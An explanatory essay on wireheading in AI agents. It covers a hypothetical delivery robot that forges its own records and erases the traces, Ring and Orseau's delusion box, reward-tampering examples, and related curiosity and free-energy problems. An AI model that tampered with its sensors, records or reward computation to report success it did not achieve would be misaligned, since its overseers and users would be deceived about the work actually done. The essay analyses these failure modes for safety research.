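# Wireheading and Rewarding an Agent for Its Beliefs About Its Own Success

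## What does it mean to reward an agent for believing it has succeeded?

In the theory of artificial agents, wireheading means raising the signal or internal state that represents success without achieving the success the designer wanted it to track. An agent is any system that selects actions to achieve some result, such as a chess program, a robot vacuum cleaner, or a language model that writes and tests code. Its designer has to specify what counts as doing well, which can be the result itself, a sensor reading that normally accompanies the result, or the agent's own confidence that it has achieved the result. A well-built agent is confident when it has done the job and doubtful when it has not, but rewarding its confidence becomes a problem if the agent can change that confidence directly, because it can then get the reward without doing the job.

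### Credence, utility and expected utility

A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Someone with a credence of 0.3 that it will rain tomorrow thinks rain is possible but less likely than not.

A utility function gives each outcome a number, and the agent tries to maximize that number on average. A chess program's utility function might give 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, as in the running example in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016).

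The agent tries to raise its expected utility, an average that Carlsmith and Balasubramanian, in *Expected Utility Maximization*, describe as weighting the value of each outcome by its probability. If the chess program has credence 0.7 that a move wins and 0.3 that it loses, the move is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4. A move with even chances of winning and losing is worth 0, so the program plays the first move.

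### Three things a utility function can depend on

Take a robot whose job is to bring a parcel to a customer's door. Its designer could write the utility function over the state of the world, s, over what the robot observes, o, or over c, the robot's credence that it has achieved its goal. In each case the robot scores an available act a by an expected value V(a):

```
world-state objective:        V(a) = sum over s of P(s | a) × U(s)
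observation-based objective:  V(a) = sum over o of P(o | a) × U(o)
epistemic-state objective:    V(a) = sum over c of P(c | a) × U(c)
```

P(s | a) is the probability the robot currently assigns to the world being in state s if it does a, and the other two terms work the same way.

With a world-state objective, U(s) is 1 if the parcel is at the customer's door and 0 otherwise. The score does not depend on what the robot sees or thinks afterwards.

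With an observation-based objective, U(o) might be 1 if the robot's position sensor shows the customer's address. Standard reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to collect as much numerical reward as it can, also has an observation-based objective, because the agent receives the reward as one more input. The probability of a reading depends on how likely each state of the world is and how likely that state is to produce the reading. An agent can therefore raise its score by changing the world or by changing how its sensors respond to it. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of theoretical agents moving about a grid, includes a tile that lets an agent modify its sensors. Every later reward then reads as the largest number the software can safely handle, around 10<sup>16</sup>, which is far more than the agent could collect through ordinary play.

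Ring and Orseau gave this possibility a general form in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). Their delusion box is a hypothetical device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. The box applies a function to each observation from the world and passes the output to the agent. Since the agent writes the function, it can receive any observation it chooses.

The simplest utility function for an epistemic-state objective is U(c) = c. A robot that ends the day with credence 0.6 that the parcel arrived scores 0.6, wherever the parcel is. P(c | a) is then the probability that the robot itself will end up with credence c if it does a.

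*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) has an example that illustrates the difference between U(o) and U(c), which are easy to confuse. An agent pushes diamonds around a grid and earns reward for each diamond in its latest view of a goal area. It can also add fake diamonds to its view, which follow it wherever it walks, like pictures taped to a camera lens. An agent with an observation-based objective, U(o), gets full credit for the fakes. An agent with an epistemic-state objective, U(c), gets none as long as it remembers adding them, because its credence that there are diamonds in the goal area has not changed. To get credit for them, it would also have to tamper with its memory or reasoning.

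Everitt and Hutter compare the first two objectives with the experience machine, a 1974 thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick. The machine gives its user the most pleasant delusions available but leaves the user of no use to the real world. In their reading, an agent that maximises reward would enter, and an agent with a utility function over world states would not. Whether an agent with U(c) would enter seems to depend on whether it would remember, once inside, that it had entered.

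### Why a designer would use beliefs at all

A robot can't observe the state of the world directly. It has a camera, a wheel counter and a satellite receiver, and it must infer everything else. This makes a world-state objective difficult to use, even though it looks like the obvious choice given the points above.

Everitt and colleagues describe the usual machinery. To plan, an agent uses a predictive model, the part of it that forecasts observations and holds its picture of the world. The full history of past observations and actions soon becomes unwieldy, so the model compresses it into a belief state, an internal summary from which it can forecast just as well. If B is the belief state, the condition is

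```
P(future observations | history, policy) = P(future observations | B, policy)
```

where the policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A belief state can be as simple as a pair of numbers. An agent that is 90% confident that a door is open rather than shut might store (0.9, 0.1). It can also be the internal state of a neural network, which is much harder for a human to read.

Every workable design relies on the agent's beliefs at some point. Everitt and Hutter point out that an agent evaluates its utility function itself, so the function must typically take the agent's internal representation of the world as its input. A robot built to value parcels at doors still has to use its own picture of the world to work out whether a plan puts the parcel at the door. World-state and epistemic-state objectives differ in the role that the belief plays, and a designer looking only at the code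 could miss the difference.

A belief also has an advantage over a single sensor reading, because it can draw on more evidence. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its satellite receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. If the reward depends on the receiver, the car gets full reward. But the car's belief about its location can also draw on the wheel counter, the view through the windscreen and the record of having triggered the bug, which indicate that it is still in the garage. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* applies the same idea, proposing that an agent should compute utility from its learned model of the world.

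Rewarding an agent for a belief requires a way to find out what the belief is, which rewarding it for a sensor reading does not. Self-inspection is the process by which an agent finds out its own credences. If a robot's credence is 0.4 but self-inspection returns 0.9, and the reward is computed from that report, the robot gets the reward for a credence of 0.9.

### Where the word comes from

Wireheading began with experiments on rats and reached computer science through science fiction. In the early 1950s James Olds, a new postdoctoral researcher at McGill University, was putting electrodes into rats' brains to study a region in the midbrain. *James Olds* (Thompson, 1999), a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, reprints his account. In one rat the electrode missed its target, and the rat kept returning to the corner of the box where Olds had given it a mild shock. He could soon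 steer it almost anywhere by shocking it for each step in the right direction. After 24 hours without food, the rat went into a T-shaped maze with mash at the end of both arms and a shock available halfway along one. It learned to go to that halfway point and stopped there, never reaching the food. The first rat given a lever that switched on the current pressed it about once every five seconds. Olds and Peter Milner, the graduate student who had taught him the surgical technique, published the discovery in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954).

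Larry Niven imagined the wire in human heads in his 1969 story *Death by Ecstasy*. In it, a detective identifies the wasted body of an old friend, grinning in an armchair, with a cord running from a small cylinder on top of his head to a wall socket. Niven called people with this habit wireheads.

In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) draws what he calls a precise analogy between the rat, whose action sends current to its reward centre, and an agent that learns from reward, whose action makes the delusion box raise its observed reward. Agents without a reward signal have no exact counterpart to the electrode, and Hibbard extends the term "wireheading" to them by asking whether they would use the delusion box. By the time of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a survey of practical research questions, "wireheading" was a common name for an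 agent's tampering with its own reward.

Researchers still use "wireheading" in different ways. Everitt and colleagues apply the word to tampering with the program that computes the reward, and give tampering with that program's inputs a separate name. Everitt and Hutter use it for a chess agent that alters its sensors. The broad definition at the start of this section covers both, as well as an agent that alters only its own credence.

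### Wireheading and badly specified rewards

An agent can collect reward without doing what its designer wanted, even if it isn't wireheading. Ring and Orseau mention a robot whose designer wants it to explore and therefore rewards it for moving forward and avoiding obstacles. The robot soon finds that driving in circles is the best policy. Its sensors work and it receives the reward as specified, but the designer rewarded the wrong behavior.

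Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, distinguish two reward functions. The intended reward R\*(s) depends on the true state of the world, and the agent never sees it. The implemented reward R̃(o) depends on observations, and it is the only one the agent maximises. They call an act task-focused if it affects observations only by changing the world. This means that O(o | s′, a) = O(o | s′), so given the resulting state s′, the act a does not change the probability of observing o. Wireheading acts violate this condition because they affect observations in some way other than through the resulting state.

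Suppose the parcel robot earns a point for every parcel it leaves on a doorstep. If it leaves them all on the nearest doorstep, it is exploiting a badly specified reward, since the parcels really are on a doorstep. If it makes its sensor report that the parcels are on a doorstep while they are still in the van, it is wireheading. Africa and Ting treat wireheading as a special case of reward hacking, the general term for exploiting loopholes in a reward, but they argue that the remedies differ. A more careful description of the task fixes the first problem. The second requires a design in which the robot cannot control the signal, because any description of the task would still reach the robot through that signal.

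The border between reward hacking and tampering is less clear in practice than in the equation. A well-known robot gripper learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be holding the object. Africa and Ting list this as ordinary reward hacking. Everitt and colleagues' test for tampering is whether the agent has changed the relation between the task and the reading beyond its intended range, as it would by putting a picture in front of the camera but not by turning the camera. By that test, the gripper's behavior looks a lot like tampering.

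### Two instructions that sound alike

"Choose the act most likely to succeed" and "choose the act that will leave you most confident of success" are different instructions, though both involve how sure the agent is and can pass for the same advice in casual speech. Let G stand for "the goal is achieved". Under the first, the agent maximises P(G | a), its present credence that act a will bring about G, and so uses credence to forecast success. Under the second, it maximises the expected value of c, the credence in G that it will hold afterwards, and so pursues the later credence itself.

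The forum post *Maximise Expected Utility, not Expected Perception of Utility* describes two similar programs, one for each goal in its title. Both use a function, CalculateUtility, that works out how good the world is according to the agent's current knowledge. The first program predicts the result of each act and runs CalculateUtility on that prediction now. The second predicts what CalculateUtility will return when the agent runs it after the act. The post notes that a designer might expect the second program to work because the designer built the agent to hold accurate beliefs. It calls the result wireheading when the agent can make its own beliefs inaccurate.

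A commenter on the post added that the second design can arise without anyone choosing it. In many symbolic AI systems, a statement's presence in the knowledge base means only that the system believes it. If the system tests for its goal by looking for a statement there, anything that adds that statement achieves the goal.

Another objection in the same discussion was that no rational agent could see such an opportunity, since it would have to infer both that an act turns out badly and that it turns out well. The reply was that the agent infers that the act turns out badly and that its later self will believe otherwise. People can do this without contradiction. Someone who sets the bedroom clock ten minutes fast knows in the evening that it is wrong and may still expect to believe it in the morning.

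Now suppose the parcel robot can either drive to the customer or stay in the depot and forge its records. If it drives, the delivery succeeds with probability 0.8, and otherwise fails because the gate is locked or the address is wrong. If it stays, it adds a delivery entry and a photograph of the parcel on the step to its records, then deletes every trace of the forgery. When it later consults those records, it will have credence 0.99 that the parcel arrived, even though the parcel is still in the depot. The robot knows both figures when it chooses, and it knows where the parcel will be in either case. It has to delete the traces because a record of the forgery would lead it to discount the entry and the photograph, and its credence would stay close to 0.

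## Why would an agent prefer false belief to real success?

Whether the parcel robot drives to the customer or forges its records depends on which calculation it uses to compare the two. JGWeissman, who wrote *Maximise Expected Utility, not Expected Perception of Utility* in 2010, described the choice with three numbers. Option A leaves the agent falsely believing that the world is in a state worth uFA, while the state it actually brings about is worth uTA. Option B really achieves a state worth uB. The trouble arises when

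```
uTA < uB < uFA
```

so that real success is worth more than the true result of the deception but less than its apparent result. The robot is in this position. If a delivered parcel is worth 1, forging is truly worth 0 and will appear to be worth 0.99, while driving is worth 0.8.

### Scoring a plan now or later

Suppose the robot picks the act that will make its utility calculation return the highest number. If it drives, there is a 0.8 probability that it will see the parcel on the step and have a credence of about 1, and a 0.2 probability that it will meet a locked gate or a wrong address and have a credence of about 0. The calculation will therefore return about 0.8 on average. If the robot forges, the calculation will return 0.99, so it forges.

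Now suppose the robot predicts the state of the world after each act and runs its present calculation on the prediction. Driving still gets 0.8, but forging gets 0 because the robot predicts that the parcel will be in the depot.

| Rule | Drive | Forge | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later calculation | 0.8 | 0.99 | Forge |
| Present calculation | 0.8 | 0 | Drive |

Over a hundred parcels, the second robot delivers about eighty. The first delivers none and ends up 99% confident about each of them.

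The two robots behave differently only if a good enough forgery is available. If the best forgery would leave a robot with a credence of 0.7, both robots drive, and an observer could not tell which rule each one uses. The flaw could therefore stay hidden until the flawed robot became better at forging.

"Prefer" is also a slightly misleading word for the first robot, which has no special liking for falsehood. It scores a convincing fake almost as highly as a delivery, and the fake is easier and more reliable. Suppose it can drive first and forge only if the trip fails. Its expected later credence is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.998, compared with 0.99 if it forges at once. Driving first gains it only 0.008, so any drawback that outweighs this, such as wear on the battery, would keep it in the depot.

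JGWeissman noted that a similar problem arises if the agent can modify the utility calculation itself. The robot could keep accurate records and rewrite the function to return 1 for a parcel in the depot, so it would have no false belief about the parcel. The later-calculation rule favors this too, while the present-calculation rule gives it 0. Several formal remedies for wireheading likewise evaluate future states with the present reward function.

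### Can the robot tell a fact from a believed fact?

The commenter who described goals as entries in a knowledge base also claimed that a typical AI system cannot distinguish what is true from what it believes. If that were right, it would be hard to see how anyone could program the second rule.

This is easy to test on the robot. Suppose its knowledge base contains the statement that the parcel is in the depot. When the robot considers forging the delivery record, it predicts that at six o'clock this evening the parcel will be in the depot and the robot's delivery records file will contain "delivered". Both predictions are about physical things. With the same knowledge base, the robot will reject the forgery if its goal refers to the parcel's predicted location, but accept it if its goal refers to the file's predicted contents.

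The present-calculation rule removes the robot's motive for creating false beliefs, but it can't correct a belief that is already false, because the robot still has to plan with whatever beliefs it has. If a faulty scanner recorded the parcel as delivered this morning, the robot will see no reason to drive today under either rule.

### Four agents and a delusion box

JGWeissman's robot has to corrupt its beliefs, whereas an agent whose objective depends on its observations only has to corrupt its inputs. Ring and Orseau asked which kinds of agent would corrupt their inputs if they had a delusion box.

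Ring and Orseau's agents are variations on AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. It discards those its observations rule out and picks the action with the highest expected total future reward. No computer can run AIXI. *AIXIjs* notes that the weights depend on the length of the shortest program for each environment, which is incomputable. Ring and Orseau don't assume that their agents are computable either, because only incomputable agents can be guaranteed to find the best strategy.

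The agent's surroundings consist of an inner environment and the box. Each action has two parts, a program for the box and an act in the inner environment. Initially, the box passes every observation through unchanged. The agent doesn't know at first that the box exists, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to assign the box whatever probability, P(box), their argument requires.

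| Agent | What gives it utility |
|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A reward between 0 and 1 in each observation |
| Goal-seeking | 1, once, when its observations satisfy the goal, with the value halving for every step of delay |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 for every observation it predicts correctly |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many possible environments as it can by some distant date |

The reward-seeking agent can program the box to show a reward of 1 forever. Let r be the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Trying the box is worth more than P(box) × 1. Leaving it alone is worth less than P(box) × r + (1 − P(box)) × 1, where the last term generously assumes that the agent would earn full reward in a world with no box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

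```
P(box) > P(box) × r + 1 − P(box)
P(box) > 1 / (2 − r)
```

With r = 0.5, the threshold is 2/3. An agent that earns 0.9 honestly has less to gain, so its threshold is about 0.91. Real thresholds would probably be lower, because the bound assumes the worst about looking for a box that isn't there. Suppose that, without a box, the agent would earn 0.25 if it looked for one and 0.5 otherwise. With r = 0.5, it would try the box once P(box) passed 1/3.

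The goal-seeking agent may prefer the box because it is faster, and the value of reaching the goal halves with every step. Suppose three observations in a row of a parcel on a doorstep satisfy the goal, and getting the parcel there takes ten steps. The box can supply the three observations starting immediately, so using it is worth at least P(box) × 2<sup>−3</sup>, while doing the job is worth at most 2<sup>−10</sup>. The agent will therefore use the box if P(box) exceeds 2<sup>3 − 10</sup>, or 1/128, and may use it at lower probabilities. If the real job took four steps, this threshold would be 1/2.

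Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs. The results show what an agent with unlimited computing power would have reason to do. A real robot might never discover its box or might fail to plan that far ahead. But the agents in these arguments plan as well as any agent can, so stupidity doesn't explain their behavior.

### Predicting the world and learning about it

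The prediction-seeking and knowledge-seeking agents do opposite things with the box, even though both have goals about their own knowledge.

A predictor of this kind makes about −log<sub>2</sub>(p) mistakes before it masters an environment with prior probability p, because each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining possibilities. Suppose the true environment has a prior of 2<sup>−1000</sup>, and the environments that contain a delusion box have a combined prior of 2<sup>−20</sup>. The agent would make about 1,000 mistakes before mastering its world, but only about 20 before becoming convinced that it has a box. It then programs the box to output an endless row of zeros, so it never makes another mistake but no longer observes the world. The reward-seeking agent can keep observing the world because it only has to overwrite its reward, while the prediction-seeking and goal-seeking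 agents have to replace their observations. Ring and Orseau compare this replacement to human drug use.

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to reduce the combined prior probability of the environments it hasn't yet ruled out. Seeing a row of zeros that it programmed itself doesn't rule out any more of them. With the numbers above, it could get the total down to 2<sup>−20</sup> by establishing that it has a box, but to get closer to 2<sup>−1000</sup> it has to look at the inner environment. Ring and Orseau conclude that the optimal knowledge-seeking agent will not consistently use the box. Their conclusion allows occasional use, and it applies to a version of the agent that plans with full knowledge of the true environment. They only expect similar behavior from the version that has to learn what its environment is.

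They then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code, so the agent can die by becoming a program that no longer pursues its old utility. In a simplified case, a reward-seeking agent can only turn into a "simpleton" whose box always shows 0. While its code is intact, it can give itself a reward of 1 at every step, so maximising reward amounts to preserving its code, and the optimal agent behaves exactly like one built only to survive. The goal-seeking agent might first hide, remove threats or negotiate so that it can use the box safely. The prediction-seeking agent has a dilemma, because it needs information to stay safe but new information leads to wrong predictions. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects itself, but survival alone doesn't achieve its goal.

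Ring and Orseau suggest on this basis that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best design for artificial general intelligence. That conclusion seems premature, because a knowledge-seeking parcel robot wouldn't fool itself about the parcel but would have no particular reason to deliver it.

### When noise looks like knowledge

Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* presents knowledge-seeking agents as fully autonomous because they need no teacher and only try to explore their whole world. The early versions work in deterministic environments, where, unlike in random ones, an improbable observation always means that the agent has something to learn.

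*AIXIjs* gives the formulas. Let ξ(e) be the probability that the agent gives to an observation e, averaged over all its hypotheses. One early version, Shannon-KSA, gets utility −log ξ(e), so it likes improbable observations. A later version, KL-KSA, gets the drop in the entropy of its beliefs, where entropy measures how uncertain it is about which hypothesis is true:

```
Shannon-KSA:  u(e) = −log ξ(e)
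KL-KSA:       u(e) = entropy before e − entropy after e
```

Suppose both agents are in a house with a closed cupboard and a badly tuned television. They have two equally likely hypotheses: the cupboard is full, or it is empty. Opening it is worth 1 bit to either agent, once. At each glance, the television shows one of 1,024 patterns at random. Every glance is worth 10 bits to Shannon-KSA, because each pattern has probability 1/1,024, so it watches television forever. A glance is worth 0 bits to KL-KSA, because both hypotheses give each pattern the same probability and its beliefs don't change, so it opens the cupboard.

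*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) introduced KL-KSA and showed that it does not treat noise as information. It also avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, and it learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) describes an entropy-seeking agent as distracted by noise when it should be trying to tell environments apart.

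KL-KSA has an epistemic-state objective, since its utility depends on its own beliefs. It is safe from the delusion box because the box changes its observations and the agent knows how it set the box to change them. But if the agent could edit its beliefs directly, it could reduce its entropy to zero by setting its credence in an arbitrary hypothesis to 1, just as it could by finding the truth. Its safety therefore depends on changing its beliefs only by rational updating.

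Trained agents have the same problem with noise. To encourage exploration, researchers often give them a curiosity reward for visiting places where their predictions fail. This can work well. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) reports an agent that crossed more than 11 levels of a Mario game with no other reward. But the paper also notes that even a perfect model makes prediction errors in a random environment, so the agent will seek out whatever is most random. The study tested this by putting a noisy television in a maze, which became the usual form of the "noisy TV" problem.

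*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the problem to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 1991 and reviews attempts to solve it. One attempt measured prediction error only on features of the world that the agent can affect, which excludes a television it can't control. The 2018 experimenters defeated this method by giving the agent a remote control. Another approach, which *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) also adopts, is to reward learning progress instead of prediction error, since an agent can't get better at predicting static.

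Progress is hard to measure, though. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) compared several rewards in a world with some random cells, scoring each by the average error of the agent's world model. Rewarding plain prediction error failed completely. An early progress reward, based on the change in error from just before to just after each update, left an error of 2.94 after 35,000 steps, worse than the 2.35 from wandering at random. On a noisy cell, the error can fall by luck from one sample to the next, and the agent earns reward for that. The paper's own method, which adds a trained network called a critic, brought the error below 3.0 more than 21,000 steps sooner than the early progress reward did.

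An agent in front of a noisy television receives genuine inputs and isn't deceiving itself. It resembles the wireheading robot only in that a signal meant to indicate success can rise without any success. In the television case, that signal is surprise, which is meant to indicate learning.

### The dark room

A goal of avoiding surprise has the opposite problem. According to the free-energy principle, a theory of brain function associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, living things act to minimise surprise, meaning the improbability of what they sense. Critics replied that the best way to do this is to find a dark, silent room and stay there, which animals don't do. The dark room would give an agent predictable input, as Ring and Orseau's box full of zeros does, but without any tampering.

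Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) answered in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, a dialogue between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. The physicist replies that surprise depends on a model. A dark room minimises H(s), the variability of the sensations s, but the theory concerns H(s | m), their average improbability under the organism's model m. If an animal's model gives darkness at noon a probability of 1/1,000, the animal gets about 10 bits of surprise each time it looks around a dark room at noon, however unchanging the room is, so it will leave. Animals that evolved in caves expect darkness and will stay.

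The information theorist in the dialogue worries that this makes the theory true by definition, since some model can be found to fit any behavior. Sun and Firestone developed this worry in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020). They argue that getting hungry doesn't solve the problem, because hunger in a dark room is perfectly predictable. They also argue that it isn't enough to say people predict they won't linger in dark rooms, because the same formula would explain anything. We could equally be said to dance because we predict that we won't stay still. They also describe a puzzle similar to the parcel robot's. On this theory, a desire to drink is a prediction that one is drinking. A thirsty person can remove the mismatch between prediction and reality by drinking or by ceasing to predict that they are drinking, and the second may be easier.

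In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark reply that some predictions resist revision. An animal in a famine goes on expecting adequate blood sugar, and this unwarranted optimism makes it look for food. The brain's confidence in a prediction determines whether the person changes the world to fit the prediction or revises the prediction. A hunger striker's social commitments temporarily outweigh the expectation of being fed. This explains why a thirsty animal drinks. But the explanation depends on beliefs about good outcomes that resist revision and function as goals about the world, and the aim of reducing surprise would not by itself have supplied those beliefs.

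Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences*, gave a different reply. An agent that wants little surprise over the long run has to learn how the world works, so it will leave the room and explore. They say that this curiosity arises naturally from the mathematics. Yet three of the four had examined the same mathematics in another paper, and its result is less comfortable for the reply. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, showed that what they consider the natural extension of free energy into the future actively discourages exploration. The usual formula, expected free energy, encourages it because it includes a term for expected information gain:

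```
expected free energy = −(expected fit with desired observations)
                       −(expected information gain)
```

So an agent that minimises this quantity does leave the room, but it does so because of the second term, and including that term needs to be justified. Engineers face a similar choice. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) describes an artificial agent that would settle wherever it expected the least surprise if it followed the conventional rule while exploring. The designers avoid this with a scaling parameter that makes the agent choose actions it expects to improve its model.

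### Would a capable agent refuse?

Tomasik (2014) argues that wireheading may be less common than these cases suggest. Simple agents mostly don't know how to do it, although they may stumble into it, as a light-seeking robot might press itself against a bulb forever. Sophisticated agents know how, but they can also foresee the result. An agent that considered rewriting its code to report maximum reward would realise that it would then stop working on the outside world. That would be bad by its present goals, so it would refuse, and it would take care not to do it by accident.

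He explains the difference by timing, since an agent that evaluates utility after the action can choose an action that changes the evaluation, while one that evaluates it before the action can't cheat so easily. This is JGWeissman's distinction again, and it means the argument covers agents that have a world-state objective and score plans by their present calculation. Such a robot gives forging a score of 0, and the better it forecasts, the more reliably it will notice that forging leaves the parcel in the depot.

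Better forecasting makes a robot that maximises its later credence better at deceiving itself, because it can predict more accurately whether a given forgery will convince it and which traces it must delete. The wireheading agent in Tomasik's own example reasons competently that faking the report is the fastest way to maximise reported reward. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent has unlimited foresight and still uses the delusion box. Capability helps an agent get what its objective rewards, so it protects against wireheading only if the objective already excludes wireheading.

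Many agents may have mixed objectives, and Tomasik thinks people do. He imagines a parent whose utility is their own happiness plus half the happiness of each of two children, and argues that this parent would refuse Nozick's experience machine because it would serve only their own happiness. But the choice depends on how much each person's happiness changes. Suppose the machine raises the parent's happiness from 5 to 10 while the neglected children fall from 6 to 2 each. The total rises from 5 + 3 + 3 = 11 to 10 + 1 + 1 = 12, so the parent enters the machine, knowing what will happen to the children. If the children fell to 0, the total would be 10 and the parent would refuse.

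Tomasik calls his argument speculative and says he has heard of actual AIs that wireheaded themselves. He also notes that beliefs are hard to fake by willpower, since an animal running from a predator can't decide that it is relaxing on a beach. That protects people more than it would protect a program with write access to its own memory. Schmidhuber gave him another reason for optimism in conversation, which was that the AIs that don't wirehead would be the ones to survive. His argument may hold for an agent that loses interest in everything else, like Olds's rat at the halfway point of the maze. It is less convincing for Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent, which can keep watching the world while it uses the box and has good reason to protect itself.

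## Can an agent that updates rationally raise its own confidence?

The parcel robot reached a credence of 0.99 by forging its records and deleting the traces. Suppose its designer makes this impossible. The robot can still choose which evidence to look at, but it remembers everything it sees and revises its credences by the rules of probability. If it values its own confidence, it might look for evidence that will make it more confident. A theorem of probability limits how well this can work, but under some utility functions the robot can still gain a good deal by choosing its evidence this way.

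### Conservation of expected evidence

Let H be a hypothesis and E a piece of evidence that the agent may or may not see. Then

```
P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)
     = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)
```

The first line divides the cases where H is true into those with E and those without it. The second rewrites each part using the definition of conditional probability. P(H | E) is the credence a rational agent will have if it sees E, and P(H | not E) is the credence it will have if it doesn't. The second line is therefore the agent's expected future credence, and it equals the present credence, P(H). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, gave this proof and named the theorem in a 2007 essay, *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. The LessWrong wiki entry of the same title lists the law of total expectation and the law of iterated expectations as other names for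 it.

Suppose the robot left a parcel in fading light and has credence 0.6 that it chose the right doorstep. If it goes back to check, its credence has a 0.6 chance of rising to 1 and a 0.4 chance of falling to 0, so its expected credence is still 0.6. It could instead look for evidence that will probably be favorable. Asking a friendly neighbour might have a 95% chance of raising its credence to 0.62. But the other 5% of the time, its credence must fall to 0.22, because 0.95 × 0.62 + 0.05 × 0.22 = 0.6.

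Yudkowsky's example of people breaking this rule comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. Accusers treated both an evil life and a good life as proof of witchcraft, since witches supposedly pretend to be virtuous. They also treated both fear and a lack of fear in a prisoner as proof of guilt. If every possible observation would raise an accuser's credence, the accuser should have had the higher credence before looking.

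The theorem also covers estimates of quantities. In an example from *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (2025), an analyst is estimating a success rate and starts with a spread of possibilities centred on 1/2. Two more trials will produce zero, one or two successes with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The analyst's estimate will then be 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3, and the probability-weighted average of these is 1/2, the same as the starting estimate.

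For a robot whose utility is simply its credence, U(c) = c, this means that gathering evidence can't raise its expected utility. It has no reason to go back and check the doorstep, and if checking uses any battery power it will stay away. It does still have a reason to deliver parcels. The theorem applies to a fixed proposition, and an act can change how likely success is. If G is the goal and a is an act, then

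```
expected later credence in G after doing a = P(G | a)
```

The robot expects its later credence in success to average 0.8 if it drives to the customer and about 0 if it sits in the depot. Under these conditions, the act most likely to succeed is also the one that will leave the robot most confident of success, so the two similar-sounding instructions lead to the same choice. They led to different choices in the forgery case because the robot was going to delete something it knew, so its later credence would not have come from updating its present credence on new evidence.

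### Utility that is not linear

This result depends on U(c) being a straight line. Here is what the robot with credence 0.6 gets from checking the doorstep under four utility functions.

| Utility function | Don't check | Check | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| c (linear) | 0.6 | 0.6 | Indifferent |
| c² (convex) | 0.36 | 0.6 | Check |
| √c (concave) | 0.77 | 0.6 | Don't check |
| 1 if c is at least 0.95, otherwise 0 (threshold) | 0 | 0.6 | Check |

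Checking has an expected value of 0.6 in every row because it moves the robot's credence to 1 or 0, where all four functions give 1 and 0. The rows differ only in the value of remaining at 0.6. A convex function curves upward, so remaining at an intermediate credence is worth less than checking, and the robot seeks information. Proper scoring rules, which reward accurate probabilities, also make a rational agent's expected score a convex function of its credence. A concave function flattens out as credence rises, so the robot prefers to remain unsure.

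A designer could have a sensible reason for choosing √c, such as making the robot care less about the last few points of certainty. But that robot would give up as much as 0.17 of utility to avoid finding out whether it had delivered the parcel.

When the robot is rewarded for confidence above a threshold, its willingness to check whether it succeeded depends on how confident it already is. At 0.6 it has no reward to lose, so it checks. At 0.96 it already has its full reward, and a perfect check would give it a 4% chance of losing that reward, so it doesn't check.

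### Designing a test to pass

If the threshold robot can choose how good its evidence is, it can do better than 0.6. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies this kind of choice for two people, a sender who decides what evidence there will be and a receiver who sees it and acts.

In the main example of "Bayesian Persuasion" (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), a prosecutor wants convictions and a judge wants to be right. The judge convicts if her credence in guilt is at least 0.5. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, so her credence starts at 0.3 and without evidence she acquits everyone. If an investigation revealed the whole truth, she would convict 30. The prosecutor can get more convictions by choosing an investigation that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. When it points to guilt, the judge's credence rises to 30/60 = 0.5,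 which is just enough to convict, so she convicts 60. She knows that the prosecutor chose the investigation to get convictions, and she makes no mistake in her reasoning.

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender can produce any spread of later credences, as long as their average is the present credence. They then solve the sender's problem using a graph of the sender's payoff against the receiver's credence, from 0 to 1. If a string were stretched tightly over the top of the graph, its height at the present credence would be the best expected payoff the sender can get. The points where the string touches the graph on either side are the credences that the best evidence produces. Economists call this method concavification. It also confirms the pattern in the table, since revealing nothing is best for a concave payoff and revealing everything is best for a convex one.

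The robot can be both sender and receiver, because it chooses the camera and then believes what the picture justifies. Kamenica and Gentzkow note a strong connection between their problem and models of people who have preferences over their own beliefs and choose what information to get.

For the threshold robot, the graph runs along 0 until it reaches 0.95 and then jumps to 1. The string rises in a straight line from 0 to the corner of the jump, so its height at credence c is c/0.95. At 0.6, this gives

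```
0.6 / 0.95 = 0.632
```

or about 63%. No other evidence can beat this. If the robot reached 0.95 or more with probability p, its average later credence would be at least 0.95 × p, and that average has to be 0.6.

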